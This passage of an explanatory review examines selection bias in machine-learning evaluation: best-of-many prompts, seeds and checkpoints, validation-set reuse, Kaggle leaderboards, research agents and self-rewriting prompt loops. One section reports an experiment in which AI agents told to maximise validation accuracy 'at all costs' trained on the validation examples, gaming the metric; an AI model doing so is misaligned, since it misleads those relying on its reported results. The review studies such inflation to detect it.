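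Perez and colleagues found the same problem in ADAPET, which fine-tunes a model on 32 examples and was then the leading few-shot method on SuperGLUE. Its developers had used validation data to choose the checkpoint and the share of words to hide during training. Over 16 combinations of these two settings, the average score was 73.9 and the best was 77.2. Choosing the settings by cross-validation on the 32 examples gave 73.0, which is no better than choosing at random and is below the published scores of two older methods, 74.1 and 76.8. Perez and colleagues did not test the older methods the same way, so their result removes most of the evidence for ADAPET's lead but doesn't show that the older methods are better.

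The models in these experiments are long out of date, but a team using a new model can just as easily hide what went into choosing a prompt, especially if a program writes and tests the prompts.

### Random seeds and the best GLUE score

GLUE is an older set of nine language-understanding tasks. Its test answers are private, so many papers compared models on the public validation sets instead. Researchers would fine-tune a model, often several times, and report the best validation score.

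Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, showed how much choosing the best random seeds could raise a score. They fine-tuned Google's 2018 model BERT 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks, with 625 runs on each of the three smaller tasks and 225 on SST. Between runs on the same task, they changed only two random seeds, one for the order of the training data and one for the starting values of the final layer, which holds 0.0006% of the parameters.

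| | MRPC (paraphrases) | RTE (logical implication) | CoLA (grammar) | SST (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation examples | 409 | 277 | 1,043 | 873 |
| BERT, higher of two published scores | 90.7 | 70.4 | 62.1 | 93.2 |
| BERT, best of all seeds | 91.4 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 95.1 |
| RoBERTa, a newer model | 90.9 | 86.6 | 68.0 | 96.4 |

After 625 attempts, the old model scored higher on MRPC than RoBERTa and two other newer models. A reader who saw only the scores could not have known how many attempts were made.

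These are all validation scores, so they don't show how much of the improvement was real. On RTE, if the successful runs disagreed with each other on 15% of the 277 questions, luck with the questions alone would raise the best score of 625 runs by about 5 points, compared with the 7-point improvement over the published score.

Some seeds may really be better than others. Dodge and colleagues compared the best and worst seeds of each type on each task and found a significant difference in all eight comparisons. But they picked these seeds after seeing the scores, and their test assumes seeds picked beforehand. After a correction for the 300 possible pairs of seeds (105 on SST), only two of the eight differences remain clearly significant. Better evidence is that one seed for the starting values ranked among the top three on all four tasks. If seeds made no difference, the chance of at least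 one seed doing this would be only about 1 in 200.

When the random seed affects a model's score, reporting the best seed inflates that score by a predictable amount. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured this inflation on nearly 2,000 datasets, using models much simpler than language models. For random forests, reporting the best of five seeds raised a performance measure that runs from 0 to 1 by 0.012, and reporting the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. The second increase is 2.2 times the first, which matches the predicted ratio, $\kappa(100)/\kappa(5)$. Logistic regression had no inflation because it gives the same result with every seed.

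### Tuning that helps only on the validation set

Tuning other settings can produce the same kind of gain. Liu and Wang (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Hyperparameter Optimization for Fine-Tuning Pre-trained Language Models*, compared automatic search with grid search, which here meant trying the few settings that each model's developers had recommended. Both had the same computing time. The table shows their results for Bayesian optimisation, averaged over three searches:

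| Model and task | Validation: grid | Validation: automatic | Test: grid | Test: automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electra, MRPC | 89.2 | 90.4 | 87.9 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa, MRPC | 90.4 | 91.4 | 87.1 | 87.2 |
| RoBERTa, RTE | 79.8 | 80.3 | 73.9 | 73.3 |
| Electra, CoLA | 67.2 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 64.1 |

In the first three rows, the validation gains of 0.5 to 1.2 points disappeared on the test data. In the last row, the gain was larger on the test data than on the validation data.

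Liu and Wang then gave the searches more time or fewer settings to vary. In the end, at least one automatic method beat the grid in seven of 13 combinations of model and task. But they used test scores to detect overfitting and decide when to shrink the search, so the test set was partly serving as a validation set, and some of these successes may be luck. The grid was also hard to beat because the recommended settings probably came from extensive earlier tuning.

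A larger validation set greatly reduces the bias in the winning setting's score. Agbaria (2026), in *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning*, ran 480 searches of 30 settings each on models with 2 to 33 million parameters. The winning setting's validation accuracy was too high by just under 0.9 points with 1,257 validation examples, and by 0.2 points with 8,980. The basic formula, which assumes independent and equally good settings, again overestimates the bias, giving about 2.6 points for 30 settings on the smaller set at 70% accuracy.

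### The best of many checkpoints

Choosing the checkpoint that scores best on the reported benchmark is the same kind of selection as choosing the filtering threshold that scores best on it. A run with ten saved checkpoints produces ten scores on the same questions, and the team reports the highest.

Choosing among neighbouring checkpoints usually adds less bias than choosing among separate runs, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model and mostly get the same questions right. If they disagree on 5% of 1,000 questions, the best score of ten is too high by 0.8 points, compared with 1.5 for separately trained models that disagree on 20%. Separate runs also differ by run noise, which checkpoints from one run largely share. In Dodge and colleagues' data, runs that did well early in training mostly did well at the end too.

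Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured this bias directly in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They took 75 fine-tuning runs, most with 10 or 11 checkpoints, randomly split the evaluation questions in half, and chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half. The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 points on the other, so almost the whole gain was selection bias. For half of each of their two mathematics benchmarks, the short formula gives a bias of 1.0 to 1.6 points, assuming 11 checkpoints that disagree on 5% of questions.

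Choosing a checkpoint on separate validation data removed the bias but did not lead to a better model. With about 300 validation questions, the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy scored 0.01 points higher than the final one on test questions, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.35. Choosing by validation loss, a common alternative that measures how well the model predicts the reference answers, scored 0.7 points lower than keeping the final checkpoint. These were short runs on small datasets, so longer runs in which performance peaks and then declines could benefit more from choosing a checkpoint this way.

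Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for correct answers, can produce such runs. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compares several rules for reporting results from 24 runs. Choosing a separate best checkpoint for each benchmark raised the average by 1.7 to 2.0 points over using a fixed training length, and by 0.5 points over using one best checkpoint for all benchmarks. The main results held under every rule, but several leads of less than a point reversed. According to the same source, most papers in this field do not specify which rule they use.

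Some teams choose checkpoints using very small tests. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) used 19 coding tasks to find the best checkpoint in each of two training runs. Checkpoints solved between 14 and 19 tasks, and each released model had the highest score in its run. In both runs, several consecutive checkpoints solved at least 18 tasks, which is better evidence of quality than a single high score. Still, the highest score on 19 tasks is a poor estimate of how good a model is.

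The bias can also be negligible. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), the researchers had chosen checkpoints on the same 100 prompts they used for evaluation. They repeated the selection on 200 random splits and found that scores on the prompts not used for selection matched the reported scores in all seven settings.

### Reasoning models and tests of thirty problems

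Many papers on mathematical reasoning report results on AIME'24, an American competition with 30 problems, and AMC'23, which has 40. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. Models usually sample their answers at random on these tests, so the same model gets a different score each time.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated more than 20 openly available models under the same conditions. One of them was R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained on the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Over ten evaluations on AIME'24, it averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Someone who reported the best of ten runs would get about 36% on average, without improving the model.

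Averaging the ten runs removes most of this noise but leaves the item noise. Wang shows that the two variances add up to the total variance. If the problems are independent, the total standard error at a score of 28.7% is 8.3 points, so about 6.7 points would remain however many times the team repeated the evaluation.

Changing the temperature also moved accuracy by up to 15 points, even after averaging over seeds. With ten runs at each of the 11 temperatures tested, noise alone would typically produce a range of about 5 points, so the largest effects must be real. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature for each model. Tuning on the same benchmark a team reports adds selection bias, but the bias is similar for all models that receive the same tuning.

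Under common conditions, some published gains disappeared and others held up:

| Model | Training method | AIME'24, before and after | AIME'25, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS (three versions) | Reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 → 28.9 to 31.3 | 22.3 → 21.3 to 24.7 |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 → 36.3 | 22.3 → 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 |
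| LIMR | Reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 → 30.7 | 8.7 → 7.8 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 |
| OpenThinker | Fine-tuning on worked solutions | 12.3 → 30.5 | 7.3 → 26.0 |

Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Among the models built on R1-Distill-1.5B, they considered only DeepScaleR's gains robust. Fine-tuning on worked solutions gave large gains that mostly carried over to the newer competition.

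LIMR gained 10 points on AIME'24 and none on AIME'25. One would expect this if its developers had chosen settings by their AIME'24 scores, but also if the AIME'24 problems had leaked into the training data. The evidence that FastCuRL overfit is weaker than Hochlehnert and colleagues suggest. It gained 4.7 points on AIME'25, about 2.3 times the standard error from repeated evaluation, so some of the gain may well be real.

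Scores on these tests are still noisy in recent papers. In *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026), the standard deviation across four rounds of evaluation was 6 to 8 points on AIME'24 but less than 0.6 on MATH, a much larger benchmark. *TGRL* (2026) averages 16 answers per problem, but its results on the small competitions still had a standard deviation of 1 to 4 points.

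Those figures describe repeated evaluation of finished models. Retraining adds more variation. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) reports five training runs per method. Its gains on six larger benchmarks had the same sign with every seed, but on AIME'24 and AMC'23 they were no larger than the variation between seeds. A large effect can still exceed the variation between training runs. In *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026), the standard deviation over three runs was 1.0 to 1.4 points on AIME'24, and a new method led the best alternative by 6.4 points, although that is only about two of the benchmark's 30 problems.

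Small gains need far more runs than most teams can afford. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between reinforcement-learning runs and calculates that a 5-point gain needs 16 seeds and a 2-point gain about 99. These numbers agree with the standard formula for the runs needed per method,

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ is the true gain. With that many runs, a test at the usual 5% level detects the gain 80% of the time.

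When each method is run only once, the worse method can appear better. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a paper on training agents to use websites, estimates that a true gain of 7.7 points would look like a loss 33 to 44% of the time on its noisiest task. An earlier draft of the paper described one skill as impossible to train after the model failed all 14 attempts. Across five seeds, the same method averaged 53% success on new examples, with individual runs ranging from 0 to 86%.

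### Which choices add the most bias

The table ranks typical cases by the bias expected if all candidates are equally good. The disagreement rates are assumptions, and real differences in quality would reduce the bias in every case.

| Choice | Candidates | Questions | Noise not shared | Expected bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints, each scored once with random sampling | 20 | 30 | at least 4.8 points | at least 9.0 points |
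| Prompts that disagree on 10% of questions | 20 | 100 | 2.2 points | 4.2 points |
| Fine-tuning seeds that disagree on 15% | 20 | 277 | 1.6 points | 3.1 points |
| Filtering thresholds, including run noise | 10 | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Neighbouring checkpoints that disagree on 5%, scored without sampling | 10 | 1,000 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |

Checkpoints appear at both ends because random sampling adds independent noise to each one's score, even if two neighbouring models are almost identical. Averaging 16 evaluations of each checkpoint would reduce that part of the bias from 9.0 points to 2.2. The figure for seeds covers only chance variation on the questions, so it is too low for a claim about the training recipe.

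The bias from choosing among 20 prompts would fall from 4.2 points to 1.3 with 1,000 questions instead of 100. Trying ten prompts instead of 20, still on 100 questions, would reduce it only to 3.4.

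## Using the same validation set again and again

Few teams fix their list of settings in advance, as the formula $s\,\kappa(K)$ assumes. After a stricter filter scores well, they try an even stricter one, adjust the learning rate for the new data, and return to the filter with another idea, all on the same benchmark. This adaptive reuse, in which teams use earlier scores to choose each new attempt, can produce a much larger bias than the formula gives for the same number of attempts.

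### Learning from noise

Suppose a validation set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and 100 programs answer every question by tossing a coin. Each program has a true accuracy of 50%, and its score has a standard error of 1.6 points. By the formula, the best of the 100 should score about 54%.

A learner can do better by using all 100 scores. If a program scored below 50%, the learner reverses its answers, so that it now scores above 50%. It then answers each question by a majority vote of the 100 programs. After the reversals, the average program is right on only 51.3% of the validation questions. But the programs guess independently, so the vote adds up their small leads. With $K$ programs and $n$ questions, the expected score of the vote is about

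$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2K}{\pi n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Random programs | Best single program | Majority vote | Either one on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

The learner appears to improve steadily, although it learns nothing. The vote of 100 programs is only the 101st attempt, and the best of 101 attempts from a fixed list would still score about 54%. But the learner designed the vote after seeing the programs' scores. Each program could have scored above or below 50%, so the learner could have produced any of $2^{100}$ different votes. The bias depends on the number of models the learner could have produced, which can be vastly larger than the number it tried.

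A language-model team could do something similar without intending to. Suppose it chooses five settings in turn, such as the filter, the mix of sources and the learning rate, from ten equally good options each. If the options disagree on 20% of 1,000 questions, each choice adds a bias of 1.5 points. If every new model also keeps the lucky answers of the model it builds on, the bias reaches 7.7 points after 50 runs. The score of the best of 50 settings from a fixed list would be too high by only 2.2 points. The step-by-step search has a larger bias because it picks the luckiest of 100,000 combinations. Real models probably keep only part of this luck, because retraining changes many answers.

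### Image benchmarks after a decade of reuse

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same two benchmarks for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 has small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000 classes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested how much of the progress was real in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, drawing on the original image sources and repeating the original labelling procedures as closely as they could. They modelled the new ImageNet set on the validation set, because most papers had both developed and tested their models on it.

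Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Sampling error can't explain drops this large, since a 95% confidence interval for 10,000 images extends at most 1 point either side of the score. So either the models had adapted to the old images, or the new images were harder.

Recht and colleagues separated the two by comparing old and new models. Newer models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images, so adaptation should have made their scores drop most. The opposite happened:

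| Model | Original score | New score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features (oldest approach) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

The ranking of the models hardly changed either. A 1-point gain on the old test set corresponded to a gain of 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the models scored almost exactly the same as on the original ImageNet test.

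The smaller drops are weaker evidence than they look, because a model near 100% has few errors and a harder test spreads the best models apart. Converting each accuracy into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve removes this effect. On CIFAR-10, the drop is then nearly the same for all seven models in the paper's main comparison, at 0.42 to 0.47 standard deviations. On ImageNet, it is about 0.32 for the two oldest models and 0.34 to 0.36 for the newer ones. The extra drop would amount to about 1 point for the best model, so a small amount of adaptation to ImageNet is possible, but it can't account for most of an 11-point drop.

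### Kaggle's public and private scores

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, offers a cleaner test. Participants see their scores on the public part of the test set throughout a competition and can adapt to them, while the private part decides the final ranking. Kaggle usually splits the two parts at random from the same collection, so a gap between the scores doesn't suggest that one part is harder.

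*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, 34 of which used plain accuracy. In 33 of those 34, public and private accuracy rose together almost one for one, and the exception had a faulty split.

They then looked only at the top 10% of submissions, where adaptation should be strongest. In the four competitions with the most submissions, the gap was at most about 1 point. The public score was too high in one of these, a contest to predict insurance purchases, and too low in another, on speech recognition. The insurance contest had 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public test examples. If that many independent submissions all had a true accuracy of 55%, the best public score would be too high by 0.8 points through selection alone.

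There were still signs of adaptation. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split would produce gaps as large as the ones they saw. In the four largest competitions, the top 10% of submissions had the most surprising gaps, and each team's first submission had the least surprising ones. But the test sets were so large that even a tiny gap was statistically significant.

The competitions with larger gaps mostly had faulty splits or very little test data. One had only 90 public test examples, another had 209, and a third had data from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that their results cast doubt on whether limiting test-set reuse makes machine learning more reliable. That conclusion applies to competitions with tens of thousands of test examples, but language-model teams often choose prompts and checkpoints using sets as small as the ones in these exceptions.

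### Why reuse did so little harm

Researchers have offered several explanations for these results, and some apply to language models better than others.

Image classifiers make similar mistakes, so testing a thousand of them on the same validation set amounts to far fewer than a thousand independent tries. Neighbouring checkpoints of a language model also make similar mistakes, but a model's mistakes under different prompts are less alike.

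The correct answers are harder to work out from the scores when there are many classes. On a yes-or-no question, learning that one answer is wrong reveals the right one, but with 1,000 classes it rules out only one of them. Mathematics problems with free-form answers are therefore much better protected than multiple-choice questions with four options. This protects only against reconstructing the answers. A team can still pick a prompt that scored well by chance, even on a task with dozens of possible labels.

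People also pay most attention to recent results and stay close to ideas they already have, so they don't combine hundreds of old scores as the coin-tossing learner does. An AI agent that only edits its current best solution is limited in a similar way. A program that keeps a large pool of solutions and draws on all of them can exploit the scores more fully.

The last explanation is that successful methods are simple to describe. A researcher may have seen thousands of scores, but the method they settle on is often a short list of familiar choices, such as an architecture, an optimiser and a batch size. A list that short can hold little information about particular validation questions.

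### Discoveries that fit into a few tokens

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested the last explanation experimentally. People can't forget the scores they have seen, but a new copy of an AI agent has no information about an earlier copy's work beyond what is in its prompt. If the new copy can reproduce a result from a very short prompt, the discovery must have been simple.

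The theory counts possible outcomes, as in the coin-tossing example. For one model fixed in advance, the probability that its validation accuracy on $n$ examples differs from its true accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. If the search could have ended with any of $M$ models, the probability that at least one of them is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $M$ times as large. Setting this probability to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

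$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A prompt of at most $B$ tokens from a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens can take at most $|V|^{B+1}$ forms. If the new agent sees only the prompt and the training data, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\text{validation accuracy} - \text{true accuracy}| \le \sqrt{\frac{(B+1)\ln|V| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This guarantee is weak in practice. With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 95% confidence, it allows a gap of about 20 points for 5,000 validation examples and 44 points for 1,000. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, because it counts every string of tokens and most strings are not sensible descriptions of a method. If only a million prompts were plausible, the limit for 5,000 examples would be 4 points. The bound also applies only to the new agent's model, not the original.

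The experiments provide more of the evidence. Bertran and colleagues used eight datasets, including census records, images and text, with at least 5,000 validation examples in each. An agent based on Claude Opus searched for good models and saw the validation score of each attempt. Another agent compressed the method behind each new best model into a short prompt. A third agent received this prompt and the training data, but none of the original code or validation scores.

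With a 32-token prompt, the third agent matched or came within 5% of the original on 38 of 41 models. With an empty prompt, it did only as well as the original agent's first attempt, so the tokens carried useful information. In one case, the original agent had made about 30 unusual choices for a small language model. A 16-token prompt preserved the model's performance, but an 8-token prompt didn't.

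They also tried telling the searching agent only whether each model beat the best so far, without giving its score. This is a simplified version of a leaderboard method called the Ladder. On all eight datasets, this agent did as well as the agent that saw the scores, or slightly better. With at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, there are only about 14 million possible sequences of answers. That limits the gap between validation and held-out scores for the last improvement to 4.7 points with 5,000 examples, or 33 points with 100. The actual gap on the five classification datasets was 0.0 to 1.9 points.

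To check that the method could detect overfitting, Bertran and colleagues gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy at all costs. The agents often trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. A new agent with a 128-token prompt failed to reproduce any of these 38, and also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64.

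The test is good at finding gross exploitation but could miss ordinary selection bias. At 60% accuracy, a tolerance of 5% is 3 points, which is more than the entire bias expected from choosing among ten filtering thresholds on 1,000 questions. A lucky choice can also have a short description, since ten bits are enough to identify which of 1,000 prompts scored highest. But if the prompts are equally good and any two of them disagree on 20% of 100 validation questions, the highest score is inflated by about 10 points. A short description therefore gives good protection only if the validation set is large.

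### Research agents that choose their own solutions

AI agents now run much longer searches than people do, and the gap between validation and test scores can make their results much worse. MLE-bench tests agents on past Kaggle competitions. An agent writes and runs training code, and its final submission earns a medal if it would have placed high enough on the leaderboard. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo et al., 2025) compared choosing the final submission by validation score with choosing it by test score, which a real competitor could not do. Choosing by test score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. The paper's best new search design raised it by about 8 points on a smaller version of the benchmark.

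The true loss from choosing badly is probably smaller than the gap. If an agent picks the submission with the highest test score and the same score decides the medal, the result benefits from luck on the test set. The gap also measures medals rather than accuracy, so a small difference in accuracy near a medal threshold can matter greatly.

Meta's *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes part of the problem to the way agents in earlier systems evaluated their own solutions, often on a new random split of the data each time. In *AIRA2*, the labelled data was split once, with 80% used for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% to choose the final solution. A separate program outside the agents' control scored every solution, and the agents never saw the labels for either 10% portion.

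The table shows the mean position on the leaderboards of 30 competitions, as a percentile where 100 is the best:

| Evaluation | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the agents themselves | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed and hidden | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With their own evaluation, the agents stopped improving after a day, but they kept improving with the fixed one. Hambardzumyan and colleagues give the gains as 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, slightly less than the differences in the table.

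Using separate data for the final choice contributed little of this, since choosing the final solution on the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it on the untouched 10%. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier decline to evaluation noise rather than overfitting. Some of the noise came from programming errors, one of which produced perfect validation scores whatever the data. Some came from lucky splits, and keeping a solution because of a lucky split is still selection bias. Evaluating each solution on a new split also increases this bias, because the solutions' errors are no longer correlated. If the errors would have a correlation of 0.8 on the same examples, using different examples for each solution more than doubles the bias.

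*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 18 research tasks, keeping validation and test data separate. Each agent attempted each task three times, with 100 steps per attempt. The agents saw only validation results, and the program then tested the solution that had done best on validation. On a scale where 1 is the full range of each task's measure, the average improvement on the test data ranged from 0.13 to 0.19 across agents, and the average gap between validation and test improvement ranged from 0.025 to 0.045.

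For some agents, the gap was therefore almost a third as large as the improvement, and far larger than the 0.001 difference between the top two agents. But Zou and colleagues ignore the sign of each gap, so a test result better than the validation result counts the same as a worse one. The figures measure how far a validation result can be from the test result, but not how much of that difference is inflation.

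A long search can also produce gains that last. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an agent proposed 99 changes to a research agent's own code over eight days. The program kept a change only if it improved results on hidden data across varied tasks. It kept seven, and the average result rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

The hidden results determined which changes were kept, so 0.778 is a validation score and may be too high. But Srikanth and colleagues tested the final version and an earlier improved version on four benchmarks not used for selection, and both beat the original agent on all four. The final version beat the earlier one on only two, so some of the later progress may have been luck or may have helped only on the tasks used for selection.

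### Loops that rewrite their own instructions

The most detailed measurements of adaptive reuse come from Hu and Tang's loops, in which a language model rewrites its own instruction. The overstatements described earlier came from the first round, before any reuse. The full loops ran for up to 20 rounds with the same selection set, the questions used to decide whether a new version replaces the current one. In each round, the model was shown four of its mistakes before it wrote new versions. Hu and Tang then tested the final instruction on 600 questions that the loop had not used.

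They wrote down their hypotheses and tests before the main runs. The runs used two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and school mathematics (GSM8K). The mistakes that the model saw came from a separate pool, so a larger selection set gave it more accurate scores but no extra examples to learn from. Each figure is an average over eight runs:

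| Model and task | True gain, 16 questions | Final score too high by | True gain, 256 questions | Final score too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The loop's own score was too high by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77, the loops' own scores rose by 12.5 points with 16 questions, while accuracy on the held-out questions fell slightly. A larger selection set led to clearly better instructions on TREC but not on GSM8K.

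The overestimate grew over time, but at a slowing rate. With 16 questions, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 after that, not counting any luck in the starting instruction's score. Each loop tried 80 rewrites, four in each of 20 rounds. If 80 equally good instructions from a fixed list produced different results on 10 to 20% of the questions, the best score would be too high by 14 to 19 points with 16 questions, and by 3 to 5 points with 256. The loops' overestimates were therefore about as large as those from ordinary selection among 80 candidates, and did not grow rapidly like the coin-tossing learner's.

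Most rewrites made the instruction worse. In runs where Hu and Tang tested every candidate on the held-out questions, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites did. When most changes are harmful, an apparent improvement is more likely to be due to chance.

### Why stricter rules did not help

One would expect a loop to do better if it demanded stronger evidence before accepting a rewrite. Hu and Tang tested three such rules against greedy acceptance, which takes any rewrite that scores higher than the current instruction:

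- accept only a statistically significant improvement;
- choose the best rewrite on half of the questions, and accept it only if it also wins on the other half;
- shrink the measured gain, using a pilot run to estimate how much rewrites typically help or harm, and accept the rewrite if the corrected gain is positive.

None of these rules produced better instructions than greedy acceptance over complete runs. On TREC with 16 questions, the significance rule ended 7.4 points behind greedy acceptance with one model and 12.3 points behind with the other. It was far too strict, because a significant improvement on 16 questions requires at least five more right answers, a gain of 31 points. It accepted only one rewrite in the eight runs with the larger model. On average, the split-half rule ended 1.6 points behind (standard error 1.2) and the shrinkage rule 2.1 points behind (standard error 1.1).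 These two rules may be no worse than greedy acceptance, but a large benefit is unlikely.

The shrinkage rule did help in single decisions on new questions. With 16 questions, it did 0.77 points better per decision than greedy acceptance, mainly by accepting fewer changes. This benefit disappeared over whole runs, possibly because greedy acceptance becomes stricter by itself. Once an instruction has won with a lucky score, later rewrites must beat that score on the same questions, and few are as lucky. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, and it can block good changes as well as harmful ones.

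One small experiment used new questions in every round. Its loops accepted twice as many changes as loops that reused the same questions, but gained 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This shows that replacing the questions doesn't always improve a search in which most proposals are harmful, but with only three runs per version on one task, it doesn't show that reuse is generally better.

### GEPA, MIPROv2 and a small audit

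The same problem appears in tools that people use to improve prompts. GEPA asks a language model to study an instruction's failures and write a better version, keeps a pool of candidates, and returns the one with the best validation score. MIPROv2 generates a fixed set of instructions and uses Bayesian optimisation to search among them. Hu and Tang ran both with newer Qwen models and compared the gain on the validation set with the gain on their held-out questions:

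| Tool and task | Validation questions | Gain on validation | Gain on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

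With 16 validation questions, validation gains were too high by up to 26.5 points for GEPA and 6.6 points for MIPROv2. A user who judges a run's progress by its validation scores can therefore be badly misled. This doesn't discredit GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets.

The larger validation set doubled MIPROv2's true gain on TREC, where both versions searched nearly the same instructions. It did not clearly help GEPA, because both versions had the same total number of evaluations, so GEPA collected only nine candidates with 256 questions, compared with 91 with 16 questions. A small validation set can therefore be a reasonable way to search widely, as long as nobody reports its scores as the result.

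Starting from a good prompt makes the problem worse, because little room for real improvement remains. When GEPA started from the best program of an earlier run and used 16 questions, the reported gain was 25.0 points on each task, but the true gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

Hu and Tang propose running the loop and then testing the first and current instructions on 64 questions that it never used for selection. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 questions needs for its candidates. In their runs with 16 questions, the gain reported by the loop was 10.8 points too high on average, and this check removed that bias. The typical error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points. But the true gain averaged only 6.2 points, so 64 questions are enough to detect a grossly inflated claim but too few to measure a small gain, which would take a few hundred.

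### Reconciling the evidence

Differences in validation set size explain most of the apparent disagreement between the studies, which found almost no overfitting on Kaggle but errors of 20 points or more in prompt optimisation. The last column of the table gives the result of the short formula used for prompts and checkpoints, with candidates assumed to disagree on 20% of examples in every row.

| Case | Examples used for selection | Attempts | Observed overestimate | Formula |
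|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle insurance contest, top 10% of submissions | 59,657 | 24,532 | about 1 point | 0.5 |
| Agents with one-bit feedback | 5,000 to 50,000 | up to 50 | 0.0 to 1.9 | 0.3 to 1.0 |
| Instruction loops | 256 | 80 | 1 to 5 | 4.8 |
| Instruction loops | 16 | 80 | 13 to 20 | 19 |
| GEPA on TREC | 16 | 91 | 26.5 | 20 |

A formula for fixed lists gives about the right size in every row, though the match is only rough because the measures differ somewhat between rows and the true rates of disagreement are unknown. Increasing the number of attempts from 80 to 24,532 raises $\kappa(K)$ only from 2.4 to 4.1, while increasing the number of examples from 16 to 59,657 reduces the noise by a factor of about 60.

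The bias is smaller if the candidates are more alike than assumed in the table. The coin-tossing programs disagree on 50% of questions, which is one reason they are an extreme case.

The other reason is that the learner combines every score it has received, while a greedy loop only checks whether the latest candidate is better than the current one. GEPA's pool lies between these two, and its validation scores overestimated its gains by more than Hu and Tang predicted for a fixed list, up to 1.9 times as much. The earlier experiments with Bayesian optimisation are consistent with this, since adaptation added to the overestimate but selection caused most of it.

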